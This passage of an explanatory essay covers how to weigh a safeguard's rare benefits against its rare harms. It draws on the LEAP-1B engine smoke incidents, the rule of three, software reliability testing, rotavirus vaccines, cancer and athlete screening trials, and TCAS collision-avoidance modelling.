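# How to judge a safeguard against a very rare failure when the safeguard can also fail rarely

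## The comparison to be made, and why neither side of it can be observed

A safeguard is a device, procedure or rule meant to prevent or limit harm. Some safeguards exist for events so rare that nobody can measure how often they would happen, such as a collision between two airliners or the release of an engineered virus. A safeguard can also cause harm, and that harm may be just as rare. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it then has to weigh one rare harm against another with few or no observations of either.

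The load reduction device in the LEAP-1B jet engine is a recent case. CFM International makes the engine, and every Boeing 737 Max has two. When a bird breaks a blade of the engine's front fan, the fan spins out of balance and can shake the engine and wing hard enough to damage them. The load reduction device is a mechanical link that breaks at a set load and frees the fan from its supports, so that less of the shaking reaches the rest of the aircraft. Pilots do not control it. The device also saves weight, because an engine without it would need sturdier parts to hold an unbalanced fan, FlightGlobal reported in June 2025.

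### Smoke from a working safeguard

Twice in 2023 the device worked as intended and smoke entered the aircraft. On 5 March a turkey vulture went into the right engine of a Southwest Airlines 737 Max leaving Havana, and on 20 December a bald eagle went into the left engine of another leaving New Orleans. *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes the mechanism. When the link gives way, oil leaks into the engine's air stream ahead of the ports that draw off air to ventilate the aircraft. The cockpit gets its air mainly from the left engine and the cabin from both, so the smoke went into the cabin on the Havana flight and into the cockpit on the New Orleans flight. One passenger on the Havana flight suffered a minor injury in the evacuation.

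The New Orleans crew had climbed to about 1,000 feet when the bird hit. In interviews with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), they estimated that smoke filled the cockpit within five seconds of appearing. According to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the captain could see nothing beyond the first officer in the next seat and thought he might have to fly on the head-up display alone. The smoke began to clear once the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, and all 139 people aboard landed unhurt. This happened in daylight and clear weather, and the captain said it would have been "extremely challenging" at night or in cloud.

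An earlier NTSB report on the same flight, *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, came out in June 2025. The board found that a software change already under way at CFM and Boeing would probably shut the air valve on a damaged engine sooner, which would let in less smoke and leave the pilots less to do. It also found that it is critical for pilots to know about the smoke and that other LEAP models need a full evaluation. The board made five recommendations and marked one as urgent, which was that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, should make sure airlines tell their crews about the smoke.

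In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that the New Orleans flight did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then reversed itself three days later, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. Boeing sent pilots a bulletin that February and revised the emergency handbook in November, according to the trade site FODNews. In June 2025 Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the software change. By April 2026 the forecast was completion some time that year and installation across the fleet by mid-2028. The FAA has promised to make the change compulsory.

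FAA staff disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The agency's accident investigators wanted an emergency order changing how every 737 Max takes off. Up to about 3,000 feet, crews would either switch off the air-conditioning units or feed them from the small auxiliary engine in the tail. This would keep oil from a damaged engine, a side effect of the existing safeguard, out of the cockpit. The review board with the final say rejected the order in November 2024, reasoning that the unfamiliar procedure would add to pilots' work at the busiest moment of a flight and might create dangers of its own.

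The dispute led to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, published in April 2026. The auditors found that the FAA had followed its policy but had not dealt with every concern its investigators raised. AviationPros reported that those investigators had complained that the agency's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and that its method "may not be conservative enough". The FAA accepted the auditors' recommendations. But it is hard to see what the board could have used instead of judgement, because it was comparing two rare accidents, neither of which had happened.

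### The test for net benefit

An exposure is one opportunity for harm, such as a flight, a vaccinated person, or a query to an AI model. The base rate is how often the feared event would happen per exposure without the safeguard. A safeguard can fail by omission, when it does not act though it should, or by commission, when it acts though it should not or does damage by acting. If the link in the LEAP-1B had held firm while a broken fan shook the wing apart, that would have been a failure of omission. The smoke was a failure of commission, even though the device acted when it should have.

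The net benefit of a safeguard is the expected loss it prevents minus the expected loss it causes. Leaving money aside, it is positive when

p × e × L > q × M

where p is the base rate, e the share of feared events that the safeguard averts, L the loss in each such event, q the rate per exposure at which the safeguard itself causes harm, and M the loss each time it does. Failures of omission enter through e, which falls short of 1 by the share of events the safeguard misses. Failures of commission enter through q. (Engineers often put the same comparison as a risk ratio, the risk with the safeguard divided by the risk without it.)

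Suppose a feared event would happen once in ten million exposures and kill 100 people each time. A safeguard averts 90% of these events, but once in a million exposures it causes an accident of its own, which kills five. Over ten million exposures it saves 1 × 0.9 × 100 = 90 lives and kills 10 × 5 = 50 people, so it passes with a net benefit of 40 lives. Its accidents are ten times as common as the feared event, but each kills far fewer people. If the safeguard causes two accidents per million exposures, it kills 100 people and still saves only 90. If the feared event is half as common as assumed, the safeguard saves 45 people and kills 50. Either change reverses the result, yet an estimate that is off by a factor of two would count as a good one for frequencies this low.

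The choice of exposure can simplify the problem. The load reduction device does nothing on an ordinary flight (supposing that it never gives way without cause), so both its benefit and its harm arise only when a fan suffers severe damage. Write f for the rate of such damage per flight, s for the chance that an unbalanced fan would destroy the aircraft if the device were absent, and h for the chance that the smoke destroys it when the device is present. Then p = f × s and q = f × h, and f appears on both sides of the inequality and drops out. If the loss of an aircraft is equally bad either way, the test is simply

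s × e > h

and nobody needs to know how often birds break fans.

The rejected takeoff procedure does not allow this simplification. It would help only on the rare takeoff when a bird triggers the device, but it would add work for the pilots on every takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that smoke enters a cockpit on one takeoff in a million and that one such flight in a hundred would crash. The procedure could then prevent at most one crash per hundred million takeoffs, and it would do net harm if the added work caused crashes more often than that. No simulator study or flight trial could detect so small an increase. This makes the board's caution easier to understand, but it also means the board could not show that its worry was correct.

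### Why the record is so thin

The benefit side of the inequality depends on events that did not happen. Both Southwest aircraft landed safely after the device gave way. Nobody can tell from the flights whether either aircraft would have suffered structural damage without the device, because each flight happened only once and with the device aboard. To measure p directly, someone would have to remove the safeguard from many flights and wait. That is usually unacceptable when the danger is serious enough to justify a safeguard, and it would also take too long if the danger is very rare.

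"Without the safeguard" can also mean more than one thing. If the alternative to the load reduction device is the same engine with a rigid link, the base rate of structural damage might be high. If the alternative is the heavier engine CFM would otherwise have had to build, with supports strong enough to hold a broken fan, the base rate might be close to zero, and the device's main benefit would be the weight it saves. The smoke counts against the device equally in both comparisons. An estimate of net benefit therefore means little unless the reader knows which alternative it assumes.

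The harm side looks easier, since the safeguard is in use and its accidents would be visible. But they are rare as well, and often the only evidence is a record with no accidents in it. How much does a clean record show? Suppose each exposure carries the same chance q of harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through one exposure unharmed is 1 − q, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − q)^n. Now look for the value of q at which so clean a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

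(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so n × q ≈ 3 and

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n exposures produce no observed harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. After a thousand such exposures, the bound is still about 3 in 1,000. In the worked example, the safeguard stops being worthwhile once q passes 1.8 in a million, and lowering the bound to that level would take roughly 1.7 million exposures with no observed harm.

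The bound means that a rate above 3/n would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that probability depends on what one had reason to believe before the record began. The derivation also assumes that the exposures are independent and that future exposures will resemble past ones.

For the LEAP-1B, the relevant exposure is an activation of the device, and there have been very few. EASA knew of none on the Airbus A320neo family when it issued its bulletin in July 2025, and as of January 2026 the US auditors had found no reports of any beyond the two Southwest flights. With n = 2, the shortcut 3/n gives 1.5, which is not a probability, but the exact equation, (1 − h)² = 0.05, gives h = 0.78. On their own, two activations without a crash are compatible with smoke destroying the aircraft in 78%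 of activations. Nobody thinks the danger is nearly that large, but the reasons for thinking so come almost entirely from knowledge of checklists, valves and pilots rather than from the count.

Simulators might supply some of the missing evidence, since h depends on how quickly a crew that can barely see its instruments finds the right switch. So far they have supplied little. The auditors found that airlines' pilot-training simulators did not adequately reproduce either the device or the smoke. NTSB investigators reported that instructors who include smoke in an exercise simply announce that the cockpit is filling with it. The investigators used the vision-dimming lenses that firefighters train with for their own simulator tests.

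### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the world

A probability such as q can express chance, which statisticians call "aleatory" uncertainty, or ignorance, which they call "epistemic" uncertainty. Even someone who knew that a safeguard harms exactly one exposure in a million could not say whether the next exposure will be harmful, because that is a matter of chance. Ignorance is not knowing whether the rate is one in a million or something else. More data reduces the ignorance but not the chance.

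Suppose that in the worked example the people in charge don't know that q is one in a million, but think it equally likely that the safeguard never causes an accident and that it causes two per million exposures. The average is still one in a million, so the expected net benefit over ten million exposures is still 40 lives. But neither possibility would produce that result. The safeguard either saves 90 lives and causes no deaths, or saves 90 and causes about 100 deaths. There is an even chance that they are installing something that does net harm. If they are, the harm affects the whole fleet at once, because they installed every copy of the device on the same mistaken belief. If q were known, accidents would occur at a steady average rate, and people could plan for them.

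Monitoring the safeguard in use can reduce this kind of uncertainty. If the safeguard causes two accidents per million exposures, the chance of seeing none in the first 1.5 million is about 5%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Installing it on part of a fleet as a trial can therefore be worthwhile even when the expected net benefit appears the same with or without it. The trial helps only if people can recognise the accidents the safeguard causes and can still remove it.

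### From a number to an argument

Engineers and regulators usually base their decisions on more than a single number. In several industries they use a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for flying by day in clear weather, for example, would not cover flying at night. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as tests, calculations, operating records and expert judgement. A case for the load reduction device would have to support the claims that the link gives way at the right load, that the aircraft can fly on afterwards, and that whatever the link releases does not stop the pilots from landing. A reviewer who was thinking only about vibration might not notice if the last claim was missing.

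People judge such safeguards in six main ways. The simplest is to count outcomes, in trials or in service, until there are enough to support a conclusion. When that would take too many exposures, engineers model the event step by step and estimate the chance of each step separately. Some statisticians start from prior evidence about the system, so that they have less to establish by testing. Security analysts tend to solve the inequality for the break-even base rate, at which a safeguard prevents as much loss as it causes, and then consider whether the danger could plausibly be that common. A more sceptical group distrusts the numbers altogether, because the chance of a mistake in a calculation can be far larger than the tiny probability it produces. Developers, including some who build AI systems, argue a safety case, which may draw on any of the other five approaches.

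## Counting outcomes in tests and trials

On the strictest view of evidence, only observed outcomes can settle whether a safeguard does more good than harm. A count of deaths includes those caused by failures that nobody foresaw, which a calculation would leave out. People who hold this view accept that counting may take longer than anyone can wait. In that case, they conclude that nobody knows whether the safeguard works, and that whoever adopts it should admit this.

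### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software shows most clearly how long counting can take. The usual requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

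Confirming a very low failure rate by running the system until it fails would take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the wait for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so with n copies running side by side, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰/n hours. That is over 1.1 million years for one copy, 114,000 years for ten copies, and 114 years for 10,000 copies. A proper test would have to run even longer, because a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

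By the rule of three, even a record with no failures must cover three billion hours to give a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, contains the same arithmetic. Its table, reproduced in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), lists 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10⁹ for 99%.

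Testers can also repair each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second needs a chance of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the trend line reaches once programmers have removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running because it would so rarely cause a failure.

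Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the bugs that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

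They also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to believe who starts with no opinion at all. After t hours without a failure, that person should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. To expect a billion hours with even odds, one must first watch a billion hours go by. (Good evidence from before the test can shorten this, which is the subject of a later section.)

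A shorter test can mislead people who extrapolate from it. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by different teams, and let them vote. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If two in fact failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might well assume independence and report a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

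Engineers can test some safeguards in much less time because those safeguards rarely have to respond and each response is quick to test. If a system has to respond only once a month, and a test of one response takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 16 days. An emergency shutdown system waits most of the time, so engineers can put it through more simulated emergencies in a week than it would meet in centuries. These tests help show how often the system fails to respond to an emergency. They help much less in showing how often it shuts down for no reason, because that can happen at any time while it waits, and engineers would have to simulate the waiting too.

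Littlewood and Strigini returned to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made enormous simulated tests affordable, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Meanwhile, the requirements had become harder to confirm. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of a newer British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹.

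Daniels and Tudor object to the whole method because it assumes that every exposure carries the same chance of failure. Their example is a program that mishandles leap days. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They add that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change does not affect the earlier results. A safeguard updated every month may therefore never build up a long record.

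### How many exposures clear a safeguard

A safeguard does not have to be almost perfect. To pass the test for net benefit, its own rate of harm, q, only has to be below

p × e × L / M

Setting the rule-of-three bound, 3/n, equal to this threshold gives the number of harmless exposures that a tester needs:

n = 3M / (p × e × L)

Without the safeguard, the expected number of feared events in that many exposures is n × p, or

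3M / (e × L)

The number of events expected without the safeguard over the length of the test does not depend on the base rate, p. Suppose p = 10⁻⁷, e = 0.8 and M = L, so that an accident caused by the safeguard is as bad as the event it guards against. The tester then needs 3 / (0.8 × 10⁻⁷) = 37.5 million harmless exposures, and would expect 3.75 events in that many exposures without the safeguard. If the event were a hundred times rarer, the tester would need 3.75 billion exposures, but the expected number of events would still be 3.75.

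So when M = L, clearing a safeguard by counting takes enough exposures for it to have averted three disasters on average. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, the world may not yet have been through enough exposures to expect even one, let alone three.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the ratio M/L. If the safeguard's accidents are only a hundredth as bad as the feared event, 375,000 harmless exposures are enough. A smoke alarm needs very little testing for harm if the worst it can do is wake people unnecessarily. The difficult cases are safeguards that are meant to save lives but can also kill people.

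One accident during the test raises the 95% upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester in the example needs 59 million exposures. The tester also needs more exposures if the same injury happens to people without the safeguard, because no large group will be free of injuries and the tester has to compare injury rates in people with and without it.

### RotaShield and its successors

The commitment to counting outcomes is strongest in medicine, and the vaccine RotaShield is a good example of why. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the late 1990s it caused 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). US regulators approved RotaShield, the country's first rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. In trials before approval, it prevented 80–100% of severe cases, according to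 the National Academies.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield turned out to cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself. Nearly all infants recover with prompt treatment, though some need surgery. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the evidence from before approval. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield. In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had the obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. If the vaccines had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost 40% of the time. Investigators looked for a causal link, found none, and had the obstruction listed on the package insert as a precaution.

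Doctors then began to report cases of intussusception. In July 1999 the CDC described the first 15, by which time the manufacturer had distributed about 1.8 million doses. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 18 infants would have fallen ill by coincidence in the week after a dose if doctors had given every dose. The 15 reports were therefore little evidence that the vaccine caused the illness, though they did show that doctors do not report every case.

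The CDC suspended the vaccine and started two investigations that compared the rate of obstruction with the rate expected for infants of that age. In the two weeks after a first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times the expected level. Overall, the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. In the earlier trials, all five vaccinated infants who developed an obstruction did so after a later dose, so those cases gave no sign of the danger after the first. By the end of October 1999, the official recommendation had been withdrawn and the vaccine was off the market.

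The trials had been too small to reliably detect one or two extra cases per 10,000. Among 7,000 vaccinated infants, that rate would produce an average of 0.7 to 1.4 extra cases, and the chance of seeing none was between 25% and 50%. The makers of the next two vaccines therefore had to run trials with more than 60,000 infants each. For RotaTeq, the CDC evaluated data on 71,725 infants and found no statistically significant risk of obstruction within 42 days (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*).

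Surveillance after approval still found 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants vaccinated with RotaTeq, about a seventh of RotaShield's rate, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *intussusception and rotavirus vaccination*. If half the infants in the trial data received the vaccine, RotaShield's rate would have produced between four and seven extra cases among them, and RotaTeq's about half a case. The bigger trial could rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's, but RotaTeq's smaller risk could be detected only once the vaccine was used in a much larger population.

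It is less clear whether RotaShield itself failed the test for net benefit. If all of the roughly four million children born in the United States each year had received it, the vaccine would be expected to cause 400 to 800 extra obstructions a year and prevent about 40,000 hospital admissions. The CDC explained the withdrawal by saying that the obstruction is serious and that giving fluids by mouth was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. In other words, the advisers compared the vaccine with good care rather than with no protection.

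A federal study cast doubt on even the count of obstructions. HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* (2001) reported that the study found slightly fewer hospital admissions for intussusception during the ten months when a million children received the vaccine. The vaccine may mostly have brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. But a million vaccinated infants would have added only 100 to 200 cases to an ordinary total of around 1,700, so a modest drop for some other reason could have hidden them.

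### What to count in cancer screening

Most people screened for cancer do not have it. Some of them get a false positive, which leads to scans, biopsies and worry. Other people are harmed by a correct result through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have troubled them. They may then have unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy. Doctors cannot identify these patients because nobody can see what would have happened without treatment. Overdiagnosis shows up only in the totals, as a permanent excess of diagnosed cancers in the screened group.

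The largest recent trial is NHS-Galleri, which tested a blood test called Galleri in England's National Health Service. The test looks for chemical markings on fragments of DNA that tumours shed into the blood. GRAIL, which makes the test, paid for the trial. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published the main results in September, in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. Researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 up to three times, one year apart. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had their samples tested, and the other half had theirs stored.

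Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) counted the outcomes of 197,146 tests in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. The tests raised 1,801 alarms, of which 937 were for cancers and 864 were false. They missed another 2,114 cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. The number needed to screen, meaning the number of tests for each cancer found, was 210.

The test gave a false alarm to fewer than one in 200 people without cancer, yet almost half of all its alarms were false because so few people had cancer. If cancer were ten times rarer, the same test would give about nine false alarms for each cancer it found. A detector for very rare events needs an extremely low false positive rate to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones.

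The table lists the trial's benefits and harms side by side. The rows for each stage cover 12 types of cancer, chosen in advance, that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths.

| Over three yearly rounds | Blood tested (71,122 people) | Blood stored (71,128 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed with any cancer | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |
| Stage I or II (early) | 647 | 559 | +88 |
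| Stage III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| Stage IV (most advanced) | 341 | 394 | −53 |
| Cancers diagnosed in an emergency | 225 | 286 | −61 |
| False alarms from the test | 864 | 0 | +864 |
| Deaths from cancer | not yet reported | not yet reported | unknown |

Testing did not reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV, which was the trial's main measure. There were 706 such people in the tested group and 688 in the other, a rate ratio of 1.03 with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.14. Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14%, but the interval just included no effect, and under the trial's own rules this result could only be suggestive because the main measure had shown no reduction.

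Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, called the fall in stage IV cancers "clinically meaningful" in an NHS-Galleri statement, because patients diagnosed earlier have a better chance of a cure. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for use across the population. If the fall is real, about 1,340 people have to be offered three years of testing to avoid one stage IV diagnosis, and nobody knows yet whether that person lives longer.

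The 237 extra diagnoses may be cancers that the other group also has and will discover later, or they may be overdiagnosis. Sasieni and colleagues think earlier detection is more likely, but they cannot yet separate the two. If the group with stored blood catches up in diagnoses over the next few years, earlier detection was the explanation.

*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* explains that screening trials normally count deaths from the cancer being screened for. The NHS-Galleri trial counted late-stage diagnoses instead, because they give an answer sooner. Its researchers will analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, but they did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

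Some doctors want trials to count deaths from all causes instead, because a count of cancer deaths may leave out a patient who dies of a heart attack after an unnecessary operation. But including deaths from other causes adds chance variation, which can hide the effect of screening. Suppose that without screening 2,000 people in each group would die during a trial, 600 of them from cancer, and that screening prevents 100 of the cancer deaths. Chance variation in the difference between the groups is about 33 for cancer deaths, so a gap of 100 stands out clearly. For all deaths it is about 62, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. To show the gap equally clearly, the trial would need about three and a half times as many people. If screening also killed 40 people in other ways, the count of cancer deaths would not include them, and the count of all deaths would vary too much by chance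 to reveal them.

A randomised trial can also miss harm that falls on both groups. Epocrates, a medical reference service, described a study that linked regional participation in the trial to modestly longer waits for a cancer diagnosis, probably because the extra investigations took up clinic time. Patients in the comparison group use the same clinics, so if the delays hurt everyone equally, comparing the groups would not reveal the harm.

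### Heart screening for young athletes

Cancer is common enough that a trial with 142,000 people can yield thousands of cases. Sudden cardiac death in young athletes is far rarer, at a few deaths per 100,000 athletes a year. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can reveal some of the conditions that cause these deaths. Doctors can then keep athletes with these conditions out of competition.

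Italy made ECG screening compulsory for competitive athletes in 1982. Corrado and colleagues (2006), in *Trends in Sudden Cardiovascular Death in Young Competitive Athletes After Implementation of a Preparticipation Screening Program*, followed athletes aged 12 to 35 in the Veneto region from 1979 to 2004. The athletes' rate of sudden cardiovascular death fell by 89%, from 3.6 per 100,000 a year in 1979–80 to 0.4 in 2003–04. The rate hardly changed among young people who were not athletes and were not screened. Supporters of screening have relied on this study ever since.

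Israel introduced a similar screening requirement for athletes in 1997. Steinvil and colleagues (2011), in *Mandatory Electrocardiographic Screening of Athletes to Reduce Their Risk for Sudden Death*, searched two newspapers for reports of athletes who had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest between 1985 and 2009. They found 24 cases, 11 before the law and 13 after it. The yearly rate was 2.54 per 100,000 athletes before the law and 2.66 after, so screening appeared to have had no effect.

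Steinvil and colleagues then found that if they had compared the years after the law with only the two years just before it, they would have concluded that screening saved lives, because those two years had unusually many deaths. Chance can easily produce such a cluster when deaths are so few. If about 11 deaths fall at random over 12 years, there is about an even chance that at least one of the six two-year periods contains four or more, which is over twice the average. A run of deaths might itself persuade a parliament to pass a screening law, and the rate would then fall even if the law had no effect.

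The Italian baseline was also short. The study recorded 55 deaths among athletes in 26 years, an average rate of 1.9 per 100,000. That implies roughly 110,000 athletes in a typical year, so the rate for 1979–80 is based on about eight deaths and the rate for 2003–04 on about one. Eight deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 7 per 100,000. The steady decline over the whole period is better evidence than the two end points, but nobody knows the rate in the 1970s. If the 1979–80 rate was unusually high by chance, much of the 89% decline would be a return to normal.

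The Israeli study is also inconclusive. It relied on newspaper reports, which miss some deaths and may have missed more in the earlier years. Even if the counts are accurate, 11 events against 13 give a 95% interval for the risk ratio from about 0.5 to 2.3, so screening may have halved the risk or doubled it. The data make an effect as large as Italy's unlikely in Israel, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

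A randomised trial would remove the problem of the baseline. It would need about 1.6 million athlete-years in each group, or 160,000 athletes followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving from 3 deaths per 100,000 a year. It would also have to follow the athletes whom doctors disqualify. Someone who stops competing and dies at home two years later no longer counts as an athlete, so a tally of athletes' deaths could fall without anyone living longer. Corrado and colleagues reported that doctors at one centre in Padua disqualified 2% of the athletes they screened.

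### The cost of waiting

People who prefer to model risks object that people also die while regulators wait for outcomes. Suppose a country has 37.5 million exposures a year and a safeguard like the one in the worked example, which really is harmless. Each year that the country delays using it to wait for evidence from elsewhere, it suffers an average of three disasters that the safeguard would have prevented. A regulator who demands a full count chooses to accept those losses, although nobody will trace a particular death to the decision.

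Rotavirus illustrates the objection. RotaTeq reached the US market in 2006, more than six years after RotaShield left it. Estimates from the early 2000s were that rotavirus killed over 400,000 children a year in poor countries, where many families could not get an infant to a clinic for fluids. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, that is around 3 deaths per 1,000 children, and more in the poorest places. Even if RotaShield had prevented only half of these deaths, and every obstruction it caused, at two per 10,000 infants, had been fatal, it would have saved about eight children for each one it killed. But it never came into general use in those countries. The American count of harm was accurate, but the low rate of rotavirus deaths that made withdrawal reasonable in the United States did not apply elsewhere.

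Defenders of counting reply that the models behind early adoption are often wrong and tend to be made by people who are already convinced. The designers of NHS-Galleri planned the trial using a simulation that projected about 20% fewer stage III and IV cancers under the assumptions they considered most likely. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation predicted a larger and quicker effect than the trial found. A separate model in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* forecast a fall of 6% to 23%. The trial's interval includes the bottom of that range but not the top.

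There was a real chance that this test would be used more widely before anyone had the answer. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* reports that NHS England had planned for a pilot programme in other parts of the country if first-year results looked extremely promising. Those results did not include data on deaths or late-stage cancers. NHS England decided not to go ahead with the pilot.

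Adopting a safeguard early can also make it impossible to find out later whether it works. Once Italy screened every competitive athlete, it had no unscreened athletes left for comparison, and researchers have argued ever since about two years of deaths around 1980. If Italy had introduced screening region by region, in random order, it could have protected a growing number of athletes while keeping a comparison group for a while. This staged approach answers part of the modellers' objection, since some people get the benefit while the evidence is being collected.

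The defenders' reply is strongest where events are fairly common. NHS-Galleri could report within five years of its start because more than 1% of its participants developed cancer each year. An airline running a randomised trial of a device against mid-air collisions could not expect to see enough collisions to compare, so the engineers who built such a device had to work out its effect from the steps that lead to a collision.

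## Modelling the event step by step: collision avoidance in aircraft

A mid-air collision is the last step in a sequence whose earlier steps are common enough to measure. Two aircraft have to come close, they have to be on a collision course, and controllers and pilots have to fail to separate them. Collisions between airliners are years apart, but American radars recorded 393,077 close encounters between aircraft in nine months of 2007 and 2008. Engineers can simulate how encounters like these would turn out with and without a safeguard. If the simulation is realistic, they can estimate how many collisions the safeguard would prevent and how many it would cause, before either kind has happened.

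Engineers have used this method since the early 1980s on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and height. If another aircraft might become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A voice in the cockpit says "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots should only look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". Airlines train crews to obey it at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

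The FAA ordered large airliners to carry TCAS in 1989, three years after an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. This history appears in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on a collision in Washington that TCAS did not prevent.

TCAS can cause a collision as well as fail to prevent one. Two aircraft that would have passed safely, one 400 feet above the other, may collide if a TCAS instruction sends one of them towards the other's height.

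### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move in the minute or so around their closest approach, including their speeds, turns and changes of height. Engineers fit the model to radar tracks and then use it to generate as many new encounters as they need. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built one from 24 million hours of American flights.

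In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used this model to help decide whether airlines should replace version 7.0 of the software. They drew 500,000 encounters and simulated each one with several combinations of equipment. The simulated pilots either ignored a resolution advisory or responded in the standard way, by waiting five seconds and then accelerating up or down at a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

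The simulated aircraft have no size or shape, so the researchers counted near mid-air collisions. These are passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and Lincoln Laboratory reckons that about one in ten would be an actual collision. A near mid-air collision is "unresolved" if it happens both with TCAS and without it, and "induced" if it happens only with TCAS. The risk ratio is then

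(unresolved + induced) / (near mid-air collisions without TCAS)

Engineers can run a simulated encounter as often as they like, with and without a safeguard, so they can identify individual collisions that the safeguard causes. This is rarely possible in a trial with patients, and nobody could repeat the two Southwest flights without the load reduction device.

Even 500,000 encounters are too few to compare the two versions of the software by simple random sampling. In a sample of that size, about 1,550 encounters (0.31%) would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. If both crews obey TCAS, about 25 would, and the difference between the two versions would be a third of one encounter. The researchers therefore drew dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and gave each one less weight in the total. They also ran the same encounters through both versions, so that neither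 could get an easier sample by chance.

### What cancels and what does not

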